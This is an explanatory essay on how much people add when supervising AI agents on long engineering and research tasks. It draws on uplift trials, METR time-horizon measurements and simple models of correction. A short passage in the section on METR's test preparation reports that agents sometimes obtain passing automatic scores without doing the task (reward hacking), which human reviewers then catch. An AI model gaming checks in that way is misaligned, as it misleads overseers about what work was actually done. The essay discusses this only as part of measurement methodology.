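# What humans contribute when paired with AI on long engineering tasks

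## What is being compared, and what people might be adding

Engineers and scientists now hand large parts of their work to AI agents, language models that run commands, edit files and read the results over many steps. People still choose the job, check the results and step in when something seems wrong. How much this human input improves the result matters for deciding how closely to supervise an agent and for forecasting when AI research could run without people. It is easy to misjudge because most studies compare people who have AI with people who don't, and that difference can be very large even when the people add almost nothing.

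*Long-running Claude for scientific computing* (Mishra-Sharma, 2026) describes one such project from early 2026. Mishra-Sharma, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, used the company's model Claude Opus 4.6 to build a Boltzmann solver, a program that predicts the statistical pattern of the Big Bang's afterglow. He knew the science only in outline and could not have written the program alone in any reasonable time. Specialist groups had spent months to years on versions with fewer features. He asked the model to reproduce every feature of CLASS, an established solver, and to match its results to within 0.1%, about how closely CLASS agrees with the main alternative solver. He worked out a written plan with the model, told it to test its code continually against CLASS, and started it on a computing cluster. Over the next few days he checked its progress on his phone.

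The new solver agreed with CLASS to within one percent across its various outputs, but it was not accurate enough for serious use in every regime. For a while the agent tested its code at only one setting of the cosmological parameters, which hid many bugs. It also spent hours chasing errors that, according to Mishra-Sharma, a cosmologist would have spotted instantly. It is easy to list what he did in those days, but much harder to say how much worse the solver would have been if he had done less, or how much better if a cosmologist had taken his place.

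### Agents, and whether anyone is watching

*Sharp Tools* (Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues, 2025) quotes a definition on which a language model counts as an agent if it works in a loop, where it acts, sees the result, and uses that result to decide what to do next. For example, an agent runs the program it has written, reads the error message, changes a line and runs it again, whereas a chatbot that writes a program and stops does not qualify. This loop lets a person leave the agent to work unattended.

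A run is attended if a person can correct or redirect the agent before it finishes, and unattended if the agent gets no human input between its initial instructions and when it stops. Mishra-Sharma's project was loosely attended because he could log in to the cluster at any time and change the instructions. An intervention is any message or action by which a person corrects, redirects or takes over from the agent during the task. An attended run may contain dozens of interventions or none.

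### Three arrangements, two differences

The same task can go to a person alone, to an AI alone, or to both together. Uplift is how much more, or how much faster, someone produces with AI than without it. Human contribution is the difference between what both produce together and what the AI produces alone.

The figures below are invented. Each gives the hours that pass before the result is good enough to accept.

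| Invented task | Person alone | AI alone | Both together | Uplift | Human contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convert an old program to a modern language, with a full test suite | 40 hours | 5 hours | 4 hours | 10 times faster | 1.25 times faster |
| Find out why a payment service occasionally loses a record | 40 hours | 36 hours | 4 hours | 10 times faster | 9 times faster |

A trial that timed people with and without AI would show the same tenfold uplift on both tasks, even though adding the person to the AI saves one hour on the conversion and 32 on the lost records. The conversion is an easy-to-verify task, meaning that the agent can check its own result repeatedly with little effort, here by running the tests. Human contribution can also be negative. If the person's suggestions stretched the conversion to six hours, the AI would have finished sooner alone, but the trial would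 still show a nearly sevenfold uplift.

Many uplift studies count only the person's working hours, so an AI working alone always counts as taking no time. To measure the human contribution, researchers have to fix the total time or budget and compare the quality of the results, or fix the quality and compare the elapsed time.

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) formalizes the distinction for questions with a right answer. Let H be the person's answer, A the AI's answer, F the final answer they reach together, and X the correct one. "Human augmentation", which corresponds to uplift, requires Pr(F = X) > Pr(H = X). "AI augmentation", which corresponds to a positive human contribution, requires Pr(F = X) > Pr(A = X). Either can hold without the other, and the paper uses "synergy" only when both do.

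Data on all three arrangements are scarce, but a small experiment with a robot dog comes close. In *Project Fetch* (2025), Anthropic randomly split eight of its researchers, none of them robotics experts, into a team with Claude and a team without. Each team had to program the robot to fetch a beach ball. On the four tasks that both teams finished, the team without Claude took 361 minutes and the team with it took 181, an uplift of about twofold. The model they used, Opus 4.1, could not do the tasks alone because it got stuck on connecting to the robot, so finishing them depended on the human contribution.

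In the second phase of *Project Fetch*, ten months later, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave the same four tasks to the newer Opus 4.7 with no human partner. It took nine minutes and 35 seconds on average. The earlier time of 181 minutes was recorded with an older model, so the comparison does not show that people slowed the AI down nineteenfold. No team worked with Opus 4.7, so nobody measured what people would add to it, but on those four tasks a partner could have saved it at most about nine and a half minutes. If people still had much to add, it was on the last step, making the robot bring the ball back autonomously. Opus 4.7 failed at this, as the 2025 teams had, but a researcher with more robotics experience managed to program it.

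Across a much wider range of tasks, the usual finding is uplift without synergy. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people with AI did better than people alone, but worse on average than the better of the two working separately. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) did the same for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies, and pooled 1,955 measured effects from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. Only 171 of the effects came with a measurement of the AI alone, and in those, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working separately.

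In some of the experiments the person alone outperformed the AI alone, so that shortfall is not quite a negative human contribution. The gain over people working alone was large where the AI was stronger and small where the person was. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), summarizing the earlier study, notes that human involvement frequently lowered performance when the AI was superior. A good part of the measured uplift may therefore come from a weaker partner relying on a stronger one. Because the experiments vary widely in tasks and participants, the averages are a poor guide to any particular engineering project, but they are good evidence that uplift cannot be used as a measure of human contribution.

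### What a person might be adding

"Human input" covers several different things, and an agent might need one but not another. Most of the examples below are hypothetical, and they build on the solver project where possible.

- Setting the goal and the measure of success. Mishra-Sharma chose to match CLASS, and chose 0.1% as close enough.
- Supplying context the agent lacks. A developer tells the agent that a small calculator program is about to go out to paying customers.
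- Grounding checks, which test a claim against the world instead of reasoning about it. Told that the solver works, a person runs it at a second setting of the parameters and compares the output with CLASS.
- Premise correction, which is noticing that a task or line of work rests on a false assumption, and saying so. A cosmologist points out that two programs define a quantity differently, so the mismatch the agent has been chasing is no bug.
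- Prioritization, or choosing which problems and next steps deserve effort and when to stop. A person tells the agent to leave the fourth decimal place and start on the next output.
- Taste, meaning good judgment between options when no test settles which is better. Two designs for the solver both pass every test, and a person picks the one that other scientists will find easier to extend.
- Accepting responsibility for the result. A researcher publishes the solver under her own name and answers for it if a prediction turns out wrong.

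*The gap between a Helpful Assistant and a Senior Engineer*, by the software engineer ezyang, uses a command-line calculator as an example. An agent asked to build one would look absurd if it also built a test suite, a crash reporter and a system for collecting usage data. But if the program is going out to users, leaving out the tests would be negligent. The request is worded the same way in both situations, and a senior engineer is expected to find out which one applies without being asked. ezyang doubts that a longer prompt can always supply the missing context, because much of it comes from reading code, talking to colleagues and experience with earlier projects.

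Responsibility differs from the other contributions because signing off on a program does not change the program. An organization may insist on a human signature long after the signer has stopped improving the work. A signer who expects blame may check more carefully, but any improvement then comes from the checking.

### Before, during and after the run

Before the agent starts, a person can give it some of these inputs in the opening instructions, including goals, measures of success, background documents and lists of known pitfalls. Mishra-Sharma advises spending most of one's time on these instructions. Even an unattended run depends on them, so "AI alone" means that human input ended when the work began.

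Someone has to pay attention during the run to correct the agent or change its priorities. Review happens after the run, so a reviewer can reject the result or order another attempt, but can't recover, for example, three days the agent spent working from a false assumption.

It is unclear how much of what people add later could be supplied at the start. Kumar and colleagues watched 19 developers work with an agent on 33 real software issues in early 2025, using a model that has long since been superseded. The developers passed on expert knowledge of their own code in 49% of their requests for a new change, and in 65% of their requests to fix a change the agent had already made. Kumar and colleagues compare this to how good managers leave the details to the engineer and give feedback when it is needed. A simpler reason may also be that people often don't realize they know something relevant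 until they see the agent get it wrong. If so, opening instructions can't replace all of the feedback, however long they are.

### An intervention does not prove that the agent needed it

How often people step in is a poor measure of how much their help was needed, because people interrupt for many reasons. A developer may stop every agent after ten minutes out of habit, or lose patience with one that was about to finish. Someone who asks for a blue button and then a green one has changed their mind, and the agent made no error. Some corrections are wrong, and the agent has to work around them.

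One episode that Kumar and colleagues recorded shows how hard the judgment is even with a full recording. The agent's tests were taking a long time, and the developer knew from experience with that code that the delay meant failure. The developer went on working by hand without telling the agent, which then discovered the failure itself. The developer knew something the agent didn't, but a message would have saved only some minutes and would not have changed whether the work succeeded.

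Other interventions contain so little information that a script could make them. Mishra-Sharma mentions that agents sometimes stop before a long job is complete, and that a simple loop can deal with this by prompting the agent to check whether the job is really done each time it reports that it is. A person who repeatedly types "keep going" contributes about as much as that loop, however many times they intervene.

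In August 2026, Claude agents produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote no mathematics except the one-line statement of the goal, but they "occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement". A comment on priorities may have saved the agents days of work, or none of the comments may have mattered, and there is no way to tell without a second run that left them out.

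Decisions that people make themselves raise the same difficulty. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists in causal inference analyze data with an agent and recommend a policy. For each of four analytical decisions, a coin flip decided which of two defensible options the agent would favor. The specialists chose the option the agent favored 86% of the time, and afterwards more than half of them rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. A record of who made each choice would therefore attribute to the specialists decisions that the coin flips had largely determined.

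It is just as easy to misread an absence of interventions. The agent may have needed no help, or nobody present may have known enough to give it. No cosmologist intervened in the solver project, and by Mishra-Sharma's own account one would have saved the agent hours. Logs of interventions record what people do, but they are not enough to establish what would have happened if people had acted differently.

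### The experiment one would want

To settle that, one would give the same model the same task many times, with the same starting files, tools and budget, and randomly assign the human inputs each run receives. In one group, the agent would get only the task statement. In another, a person could run the code and report what happened, without offering advice. In a third, the person could point out false assumptions but not suggest what to do next, and so on through the list. One group should receive empty messages ("please continue") when a person would otherwise have stepped in, to separate the effect of a message's content from the effect of being prompted at all. Graders would score the results without knowing which condition each run came from. Each condition would need several runs, because an agent rarely does a long job the same way twice.

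Testing the inputs one at a time would miss cases where either of two inputs is enough to prevent a failure. For example, if a well-chosen measure of success and a later grounding check would each catch the same error, the run would fail only if both were removed. An experimenter would therefore have to test combinations. Even with responsibility left out, six inputs that can each be on or off make 64 combinations, and each run takes several days. A less demanding experiment would copy the agent's files and message history at the moment someone intervenes, deliver the message to only one copy, and let both finish.

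The model has to stay the same throughout the comparison because what people add depends on which agent they work with. In *CollabSkill*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly paired 93 workers with five agents over 386 sessions and treated each score as the sum of the agent's skill, the person's skill and chance. OpenAI's Codex scored higher than Anthropic's Claude Code when the agents worked alone, but Claude Code scored higher in the sessions with people. The estimates of each person's skill show how workers compare with one another, but not how much any of them adds to what the agent achieves alone.

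None of these designs requires anyone to work without AI, which is an advantage because people increasingly refuse to. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that so many developers declined to join an uplift study that required working without AI that its results became unreliable. METR, the nonprofit that ran the study and measures what AI systems can do, later took a different approach in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Every participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same program for training a model, and was randomly assigned either Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Participants using Fable 5 achieved in about 4.4 hours what those using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. That is the gain from giving people a better model. The same set-up could measure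 human contribution if everyone used the same model and were randomly assigned different rules about what they could do.

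## What agents complete when working alone

The most widely used measurements of agents working alone come from METR, which summarizes an agent's performance as a time horizon. This is the length of task, measured in the time a human expert needs, that the agent completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours.

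### From human timings to a horizon

METR first times people on the tasks it gives agents, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It contracts professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents and work as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives unusually slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average would. Where METR has no reliable timing, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while testing the task.

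Next, agents attempt the same tasks. METR connects the model to its tools, tries this set-up on a few practice tasks, and does six independent runs of every task in the main set. Each run ends when the agent finishes or reaches a limit on time or text, and an automatic check determines whether it succeeded.

The last step is to fit a curve that relates success to the logarithm of task length:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

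Here p is the probability of success, t the time the task takes a human, h the 50% horizon and b the slope. The difference log₂ h − log₂ t is the number of doublings that separate the task from the horizon. It is zero for a task at the horizon, so p is one half. Each doubling of the task's length multiplies the odds of success by exp(−b), which is about 0.55 if b is 0.6. An agent with a 12-hour horizon and that slope would succeed on 50% of 12-hour tasks, 35% of 24-hour tasks and 23% of 48-hour tasks.

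The slope also determines how much the horizon shortens at higher reliability. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), who introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. This implies a slope between about 0.54 and 0.69, so 0.6 is a fair value for an illustration.

An agent's 12-hour horizon describes the difficulty of a task by how long a human expert would need for it, though it is commonly misread as how long the agent can work by itself. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, partly because they often write a program in one go and need to look up less. An agent might therefore finish one 12-hour task in two hours, but it might also work on another for three days and fail. METR would count a thousand one-hour math problems as a one-hour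 task done a thousand times, not as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one.

The 50% success rate is also an average over very different tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. For someone deciding whether to supervise such an agent, knowing which group a task belongs to would be more useful than knowing the horizon.

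### The trend and the November 2026 update

Kwa and colleagues found in March 2025 that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Progress then sped up. GPT-5 reached two hours and 17 minutes by August 2025, and in early 2026 METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) says she predicted in January that the best horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. By March she considered her forecasts for software far too conservative.

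METR's measurements were becoming very imprecise by the time of Opus 4.6, for which the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. To find the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks on which the agent fails, and it was running out of them. It had few long tasks, and it more often had to guess how long those would take a human. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable with its existing tasks.

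On 20 November 2026, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), using a suite with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. On the old seven-month trend, going from 12 hours to a 40-hour week would have taken about a year. METR reported the two figures nine months apart, but used different sets of tasks to measure them.

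The update also includes tasks that no automatic check can score. METR asked models to design AI evaluations that its researchers could use, and its staff judged none of the designs good enough. The best came from Claude Opus 5.5, which METR rated "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that developers train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and is much easier to apply when a computer can tell which attempts succeeded.

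These tests measure taste and prioritization, so they suggest where people might still contribute. But they compare models with people or with a standard people set, and nobody tested what a METR researcher and Opus 5.5 would have designed together. There are also few such tasks, so it's hard to predict how quickly models will improve at them.

Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, as Faisal reports, so the exact horizons deserve less trust than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's earlier data to see how much uncertainty in human times matters. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's testers as a group were fast or slow by as much as individual testers differ. Accounting for people's failed attempts, which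 METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. The trend could still be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger testers, because those tasks would then look shorter than they are. Whether METR did so can't be determined from the available data.

The same proportional increase in time horizon can require different amounts of improvement in a model's ability, depending on where it starts. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) fitted a flexible curve to the relation between how long tasks take humans and how difficult they are for AI. Difficulty hardly rose between two and 30 minutes of human time, but rose steadily for shorter and longer tasks. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a three-minute horizon to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

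It is unclear how well the results carry over to ordinary work. According to Faisal, OpenAI reported in the same week that its models do worse on tasks its employees actually give them than on METR's original suite. The writer Ramez Naam compared company data with METR's trend and estimated that models at Google complete real tasks with 80% reliability only when the tasks take a human up to about nine minutes. The adjusted figure for OpenAI was 16 minutes. Extrapolating from METR's chart gives horizons 33 and 41 times as long. The gap reflects differences in both the tasks and how people judged success, so it is too rough to use as a correction factor. It is still a good reason not to assume that an agent with a one-week horizon can do a week of an employee's work.

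### What people supply before the test starts

Before an agent starts one of METR's tests, people have already written a clear specification and decided what counts as success. ezyang's calculator would make a poor task for this suite unless the instructions specified the users, because the right amount of testing depends on who will use the program. The agent should rarely need to correct false premises, because the designers of a well-specified task have tried to remove them. The agent also doesn't have to decide whether the task is worth doing.

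People also prepare the environment. METR chooses the software that connects the model to its tools and adjusts it when practice runs fail for reasons unrelated to the model's ability. When the equipment breaks during an evaluation, the staff fix it and restart the runs. In ordinary use, an agent that lacks a password or encounters a broken server may have to wait until somebody notices.

People also have to check the automatic scores, because agents sometimes find a way to get a passing score without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. METR searches the runs for signs of this, and several people review the suspicious ones and correct the scores. A company that relied on the same automatic check without reviewers would accept some work that METR counts as failed.

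The human testers worked under similar conditions and without much background knowledge. METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who knows the project well might need much less time, and might know things that neither the freelancer nor the agent could learn from the files. The time horizon is therefore a poor measure of how an agent compares with an experienced colleague, who is usually the person available to correct it.

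Kwa and colleagues read records of about 30 failed runs each from an older and a newer model. The newer model was much better at changing course after a mistake, while the older one tended to repeat the action that had failed. But agents still seemed to struggle when the environment gave no clear feedback or when they had to look for relevant information. Those models date from 2024 or earlier, and agents have since completed far longer projects when the work was easy to verify, such as the computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, where the proof checker supplied the feedback.

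One of the paper's main authors later described the measure's limits in a note for METR. Horizons on tasks that require using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than on software tasks, and the author put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. The suite at that time contained no tasks that had a person and an agent exchange messages during the work. The author points out that if a model reached a three-year horizon, it would be unclear whether the model could do a three-year project alone or only with the feedback an employee gets from a manager.

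### Passing the tests and being fit to merge

METR's *Research Update*, a small study from August 2025, examines the difference between passing automatic tests and finishing the job. It uses 18 real requests for changes from two large open-source projects, the JavaScript library stdlib-js and the Python testing tool hypothesis. The projects' maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, had needed between 20 minutes and four hours for each change, and 1.3 hours on average. For each task, METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, a working copy of the project so that it didn't have to install anything, and asked it to make the change.

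The researchers scored the results in two ways. For an automatic score, they ran tests that the agent had never seen, which the maintainers had written for their own version of the change. They also reviewed one run per task by hand, looking for missing functions, inadequate tests, missing documentation, formatting errors and other quality problems. They counted a change as fit to merge into the project only if it had none of these. They excluded runs in which the agent had found the maintainers' solution online, which left 15 reviewed changes.

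The agent passed the tests on 38% of its attempts, plus or minus 19 percentage points. None of the 15 changes was fit to merge. Four of them had passed the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and three had formatting errors.

The researchers estimated how long a person would need to make each change usable. The average was 42 minutes across all 15 changes and 26 minutes for the four that passed the tests, which is about a third of the time the maintainers had taken to do the whole job. The project would have refused those four changes without the repairs, but their automatic scores would have been the same before and after.

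Four changes is a very small sample, and the people who estimated the repair times had not written the originals. Both projects have hundreds of contributors and require more documentation and tidier code than most software does. The researchers also used a simple agent and thought that better instructions might have closed some of the gap. A person could point out many of the faults, such as a missing page of documentation, in one sentence, but a standing instruction or a second model acting as reviewer might also have caught them. The study shows that the agent's work was incomplete, but it does not show that only a person could have completed it.

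Later work suggests a smaller gap. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a short news summary from April, reports that maintainers rejected half of the changes that had passed the tests of SWE-bench, a popular benchmark made from real software requests, for poor code quality and breaches of the project's conventions. If the other half were acceptable, that is a clear improvement on none out of four, although the tasks, models and reviewers were all different. An agent's pass rate on such a benchmark can therefore be about twice the rate at which it produces work that maintainers will accept. METR's newer tests of evaluation design depend even more on human judgment, since a design has no hidden test to pass and is only as good as the researchers who might use it think it is.

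### A simple model of correction

An agent's time horizon isn't enough to tell how much it would help to check on the agent now and then. One way to estimate this roughly is to assume something about how runs fail. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord of the University of Oxford proposed the simplest assumption, that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. He found that this fits METR's data well. The chance of success then falls exponentially as tasks get longer, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life. One rationale, given in the web version of the paper on Forethought's site, is that a task consists of many steps and failing at any one of them can end the attempt.

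Under this hypothesis, an agent with a 12-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing each 12-hour stretch of a task. A 48-hour task contains four such stretches, so the agent finishes it with probability 0.5⁴, or about 6%.

If a person checks the work after every stretch and repairs 80% of the failures, the chance of getting through a stretch rises from 0.5 to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9, and the chance of finishing the task rises to 0.9⁴, or 66%. If the person repairs only 40% of the failures, each stretch succeeds with probability 0.7 and the whole task with probability 24%. Doubling the repair rate almost triples the chance of finishing because all four stretches have to succeed. The agent alone would finish 6% of the time, so the more capable person adds about 60 percentage points and the other about 18.

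METR's fitted curve, with a slope of 0.6, predicts a success rate of about 23% for the same 48-hour task with no checks, nearly four times the rate under the half-life hypothesis. The half-life hypothesis predicts almost the same 23% when a person repairs 40% of the failures. A 24% success rate in attended runs would therefore suggest that the person had quadrupled the rate under the half-life hypothesis, but had added almost nothing under METR's curve.

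Both curves fit the data reasonably well because they differ most for tasks much longer or shorter than the horizon, where METR has the least information.

| Task length, for an agent with a 12-hour horizon | Half-life hypothesis | METR's curve, slope 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 84% | 77% |
| 6 hours | 71% | 65% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 24 hours | 25% | 35% |
| 48 hours | 6% | 23% |

The 80% horizon gives some evidence against the half-life hypothesis. If failure were equally likely in every minute of every task, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon, but Kwa and colleagues found it to be between a quarter and a sixth. The value of 0.6 is also inexact. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) estimates slopes of about 0.74 and 0.77 for two later models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. With those slopes, the unattended success rate would be around 18%.

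The curves may differ because some tasks suit an agent better than others. If each task has its own constant failure rate, the tasks on which the agent is likely to fail lower the average success rate at short lengths, while those on which it rarely fails keep the average up at long ones. Zhao shows that some mixture of such tasks reproduces METR's curve exactly, provided the slope is no more than about 0.69.

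To add the person back to this mixed version, let q be the chance that the agent gets through 12 hours of a given task. If the person repairs 80% of failures, the agent finishes 48 hours with probability (0.8 + 0.2q)⁴. Averaging this over tasks requires only the averages of q, q², q³ and q⁴, which are the values of METR's curve at 12, 24, 36 and 48 hours.

| Chance of finishing the 48-hour task | No checks | 40% of failures repaired | 80% of failures repaired |
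|---|---|---|---|
| Same failure rate on every task | 6% | 24% | 66% |
| Failure rates differ, average follows METR's curve | 23% | 35% | 68% |

The capable person brings the result to about two thirds in both versions. The agent would have achieved more of that alone in the second version, so the human contribution falls from 60 points to 45. The less capable person's contribution falls from 18 points to 12.

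### Whether failure becomes likelier as the work goes on

In February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord gave up the constant failure rate and accepted a new analysis that fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution. Its additional parameter, k, is 1 if the failure rate is constant, below 1 if the rate falls as the task goes on, and above 1 if it rises. The fitted k was below 1 for every model, near 0.6 for most of them, and about 0.37 for people. (This k is a different quantity from METR's slope b, although both happen to be near 0.6.) With a k of 0.6, the agent in the example would finish 20% of 48-hour tasks alone, which is close to the figure from METR's curve.

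Ord argues that an agent becomes less likely to fail once it gets through the early part of a task. If so, a supervisor should check early and leave the agent alone later. Zhao objects that the data can't establish this. If tasks differ in difficulty, the long tasks an agent completes will mostly be those that suit it, so the failure rate will appear to fall even if it is constant or rising within each task.

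Repeated runs of the same task help separate the two explanations. If the outcomes often differ, chance during the run matters a lot. If they are nearly always the same, the outcome depends mostly on the task. Zhao, citing Nguyen and Fithian, reports that in METR's data, runs by the same model on the same task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. Zhao used how often two runs both succeed to estimate how the failure rate changes during a task, and found no model for which the evidence clearly favored a falling rate. For the five strongest models in METR's original data, the estimates suggested a rising rate. In the larger suite from January 2026, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human completion times.

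*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), which tested agents step by step on business decisions, also reports that failures become more frequent as the work goes on. But Zhao's result could also arise because a task's difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time a person needs to complete it, without anything getting worse during the run. Distinguishing between these explanations would require stopping the same task at several lengths, which METR's data don't allow.

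The kind of human input that would be useful depends on why the agent fails. If errors build up in its files and message history, a person could help by returning it to the last good version, and a script that did this at regular intervals might help nearly as much. If certain tasks are beyond the agent, restarting it would help little, and the person would have to supply the missing knowledge or do the difficult part.

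### What the correction model leaves out

The model assumes that an agent can't succeed after a failure unless a person repairs it, but agents that notice their own errors can sometimes recover. An agent that makes a mistake in the fifth hour and discovers it in the twentieth has lost time but may still finish. If a person corrected the mistake at hour 12, the model would count that person as having saved the run, even though the agent might have finished without help. The developer in Kumar and colleagues' study who saw a failure before the agent did was in a similar position.

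METR's horizons already include whatever the agent corrects by itself, since it is free to do so during a test. The remaining failures are those it didn't notice or couldn't fix. As agents get better at catching ordinary mistakes, more of the mistakes left for people will be obscure, so the share people can repair may fall even as the horizon grows. The METR author's note makes a similar point about labor: an agent that needs half as many interventions may fail in more complicated ways that each take a person longer to fix.

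The model also assumes that the repair rate stays the same however long an error goes unnoticed, which leads to the absurd result that checking more often can lower the chance of success. With 80% of failures repaired and a constant failure rate, that chance is 62% with a check every six hours, 66% with a check every 12 hours, and 81% with a single check at the end. This happens because one successful repair at the end fixes all 48 hours of work in the model, however many errors it contains. In practice, an early mistake usually gets harder to find and undo as more work comes to depend on it, so the model can't be used to decide how often to check. It also leaves out the cost of the person's time and assumes that a correction never makes things worse.

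It does explain why occasional supervision can matter so much on tasks several times longer than the agent's horizon, and why the value of supervision depends on the ratio of task length to horizon. The 48-hour example assumes a constant failure rate, checks every 12 hours and 80% of failures repaired. If the agent's horizon grows from 12 hours to 48, its success rate alone rises from 6% to 50%, and the person raises that to 88%. With a 480-hour horizon, the agent succeeds 93% of the time alone, and the person adds about five points. But people tend to give better agents bigger jobs. If the task and the time between checks grow as fast as the horizon, the person adds 60 points, the same as with the 12-hour horizon.

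Small improvements in reliability can still matter when failures have serious consequences. The METR author notes that some work needs a success rate of 98% or more before it makes sense to hand it over entirely, and estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take around 300 very different tasks at each length. According to Ord, the Weibull distribution puts the 99% horizon at a twentieth of what METR's curve implies. For work that needs such high reliability, current data don't show how long an agent can safely go unsupervised.

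The model covers only whether the result passes or fails, so it leaves out the contribution of a person who picks the more useful of two correct designs or realizes that the task isn't worth finishing. The repair rates of 40% and 80% are also invented, and METR's measurements can't provide real ones because nobody intervenes in its runs.

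## How much AI adds to people: trials and surveys

Unlike METR's horizon tests, trials and surveys include people, but nearly all measure uplift, which is how much AI adds to people, rather than what the people contribute. The estimates range from a slowdown in early 2025 to a fourfold gain a year later. Part of that range comes from better models, but much of it comes from differences in what the researchers counted.

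### The 2025 trial in which AI slowed developers down

The best-known result comes from a randomized trial that used AI models long since superseded. Becker, Rush and colleagues ran it for METR between February and June 2025 and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). They paid 16 developers $150 an hour to complete 246 tasks on open-source projects. On average, the developers had worked on their projects for five years and made 1,500 contributions, and the projects had more than a million lines of code.

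Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and split up any likely to take more than two hours. They then forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. Next, a simulated coin flip decided whether AI was allowed. If it was, the developer could use any AI tool, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chat assistant and agent, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Developers submitted each finished change to the project for review as usual, made any corrections the reviewers wanted, and reported the total time.

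Fixing the list of tasks before random assignment makes the result easier to interpret. Earlier field experiments counted lines of code or the number of changes submitted. AI can raise both without anyone getting more done, because it may write longer code for the same purpose or encourage people to split one change into several.

To estimate the effect, the researchers fitted this equation:

log T = α + βA + δ log F + ε

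Here T is the time a task took, A is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and ε is the remaining variation. Including F adjusts for the difficulty of the task. The proportional change in time due to AI is exp(β) − 1. The estimate was +19%, with a 95% confidence interval from +2% to +39%, so tasks took longer with AI. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks in the AI group happened to be slightly longer to begin with, which the adjustment corrects for.

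Before starting, the developers expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had reduced it by 20%. Outside experts were even further off, with economists predicting a reduction of 39% and machine learning specialists 38%. The developers' forecasts for individual tasks correlated fairly well with the actual times, at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without. They could tell which tasks would take longer, but even after using AI they believed it had saved them time when it had slowed them down. People's own estimates of their uplift may therefore be unreliable.

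Screen recordings give some idea of where the time went. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for output and reviewing it. They were also idle somewhat more often. Reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output took about 9% of the time, and waiting for it took about 4%.

### What the developers knew and the AI didn't

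Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five, though they warn that the subgroups are too small for firm conclusions. Several of the explanations concern things the developers could do that the AI couldn't.

One is unwritten knowledge of the code. Developers complained that the AI behaved like a newcomer to the project and made its edits in the wrong place. One explained that a line had to stay because of an odd case of backward compatibility. The model lacked this context because it didn't know the data that the code would have to handle, and the developer found it very hard to convey such things in a prompt. This fits what Kumar and colleagues saw around the same time, that developers kept supplying expert knowledge as the work went on.

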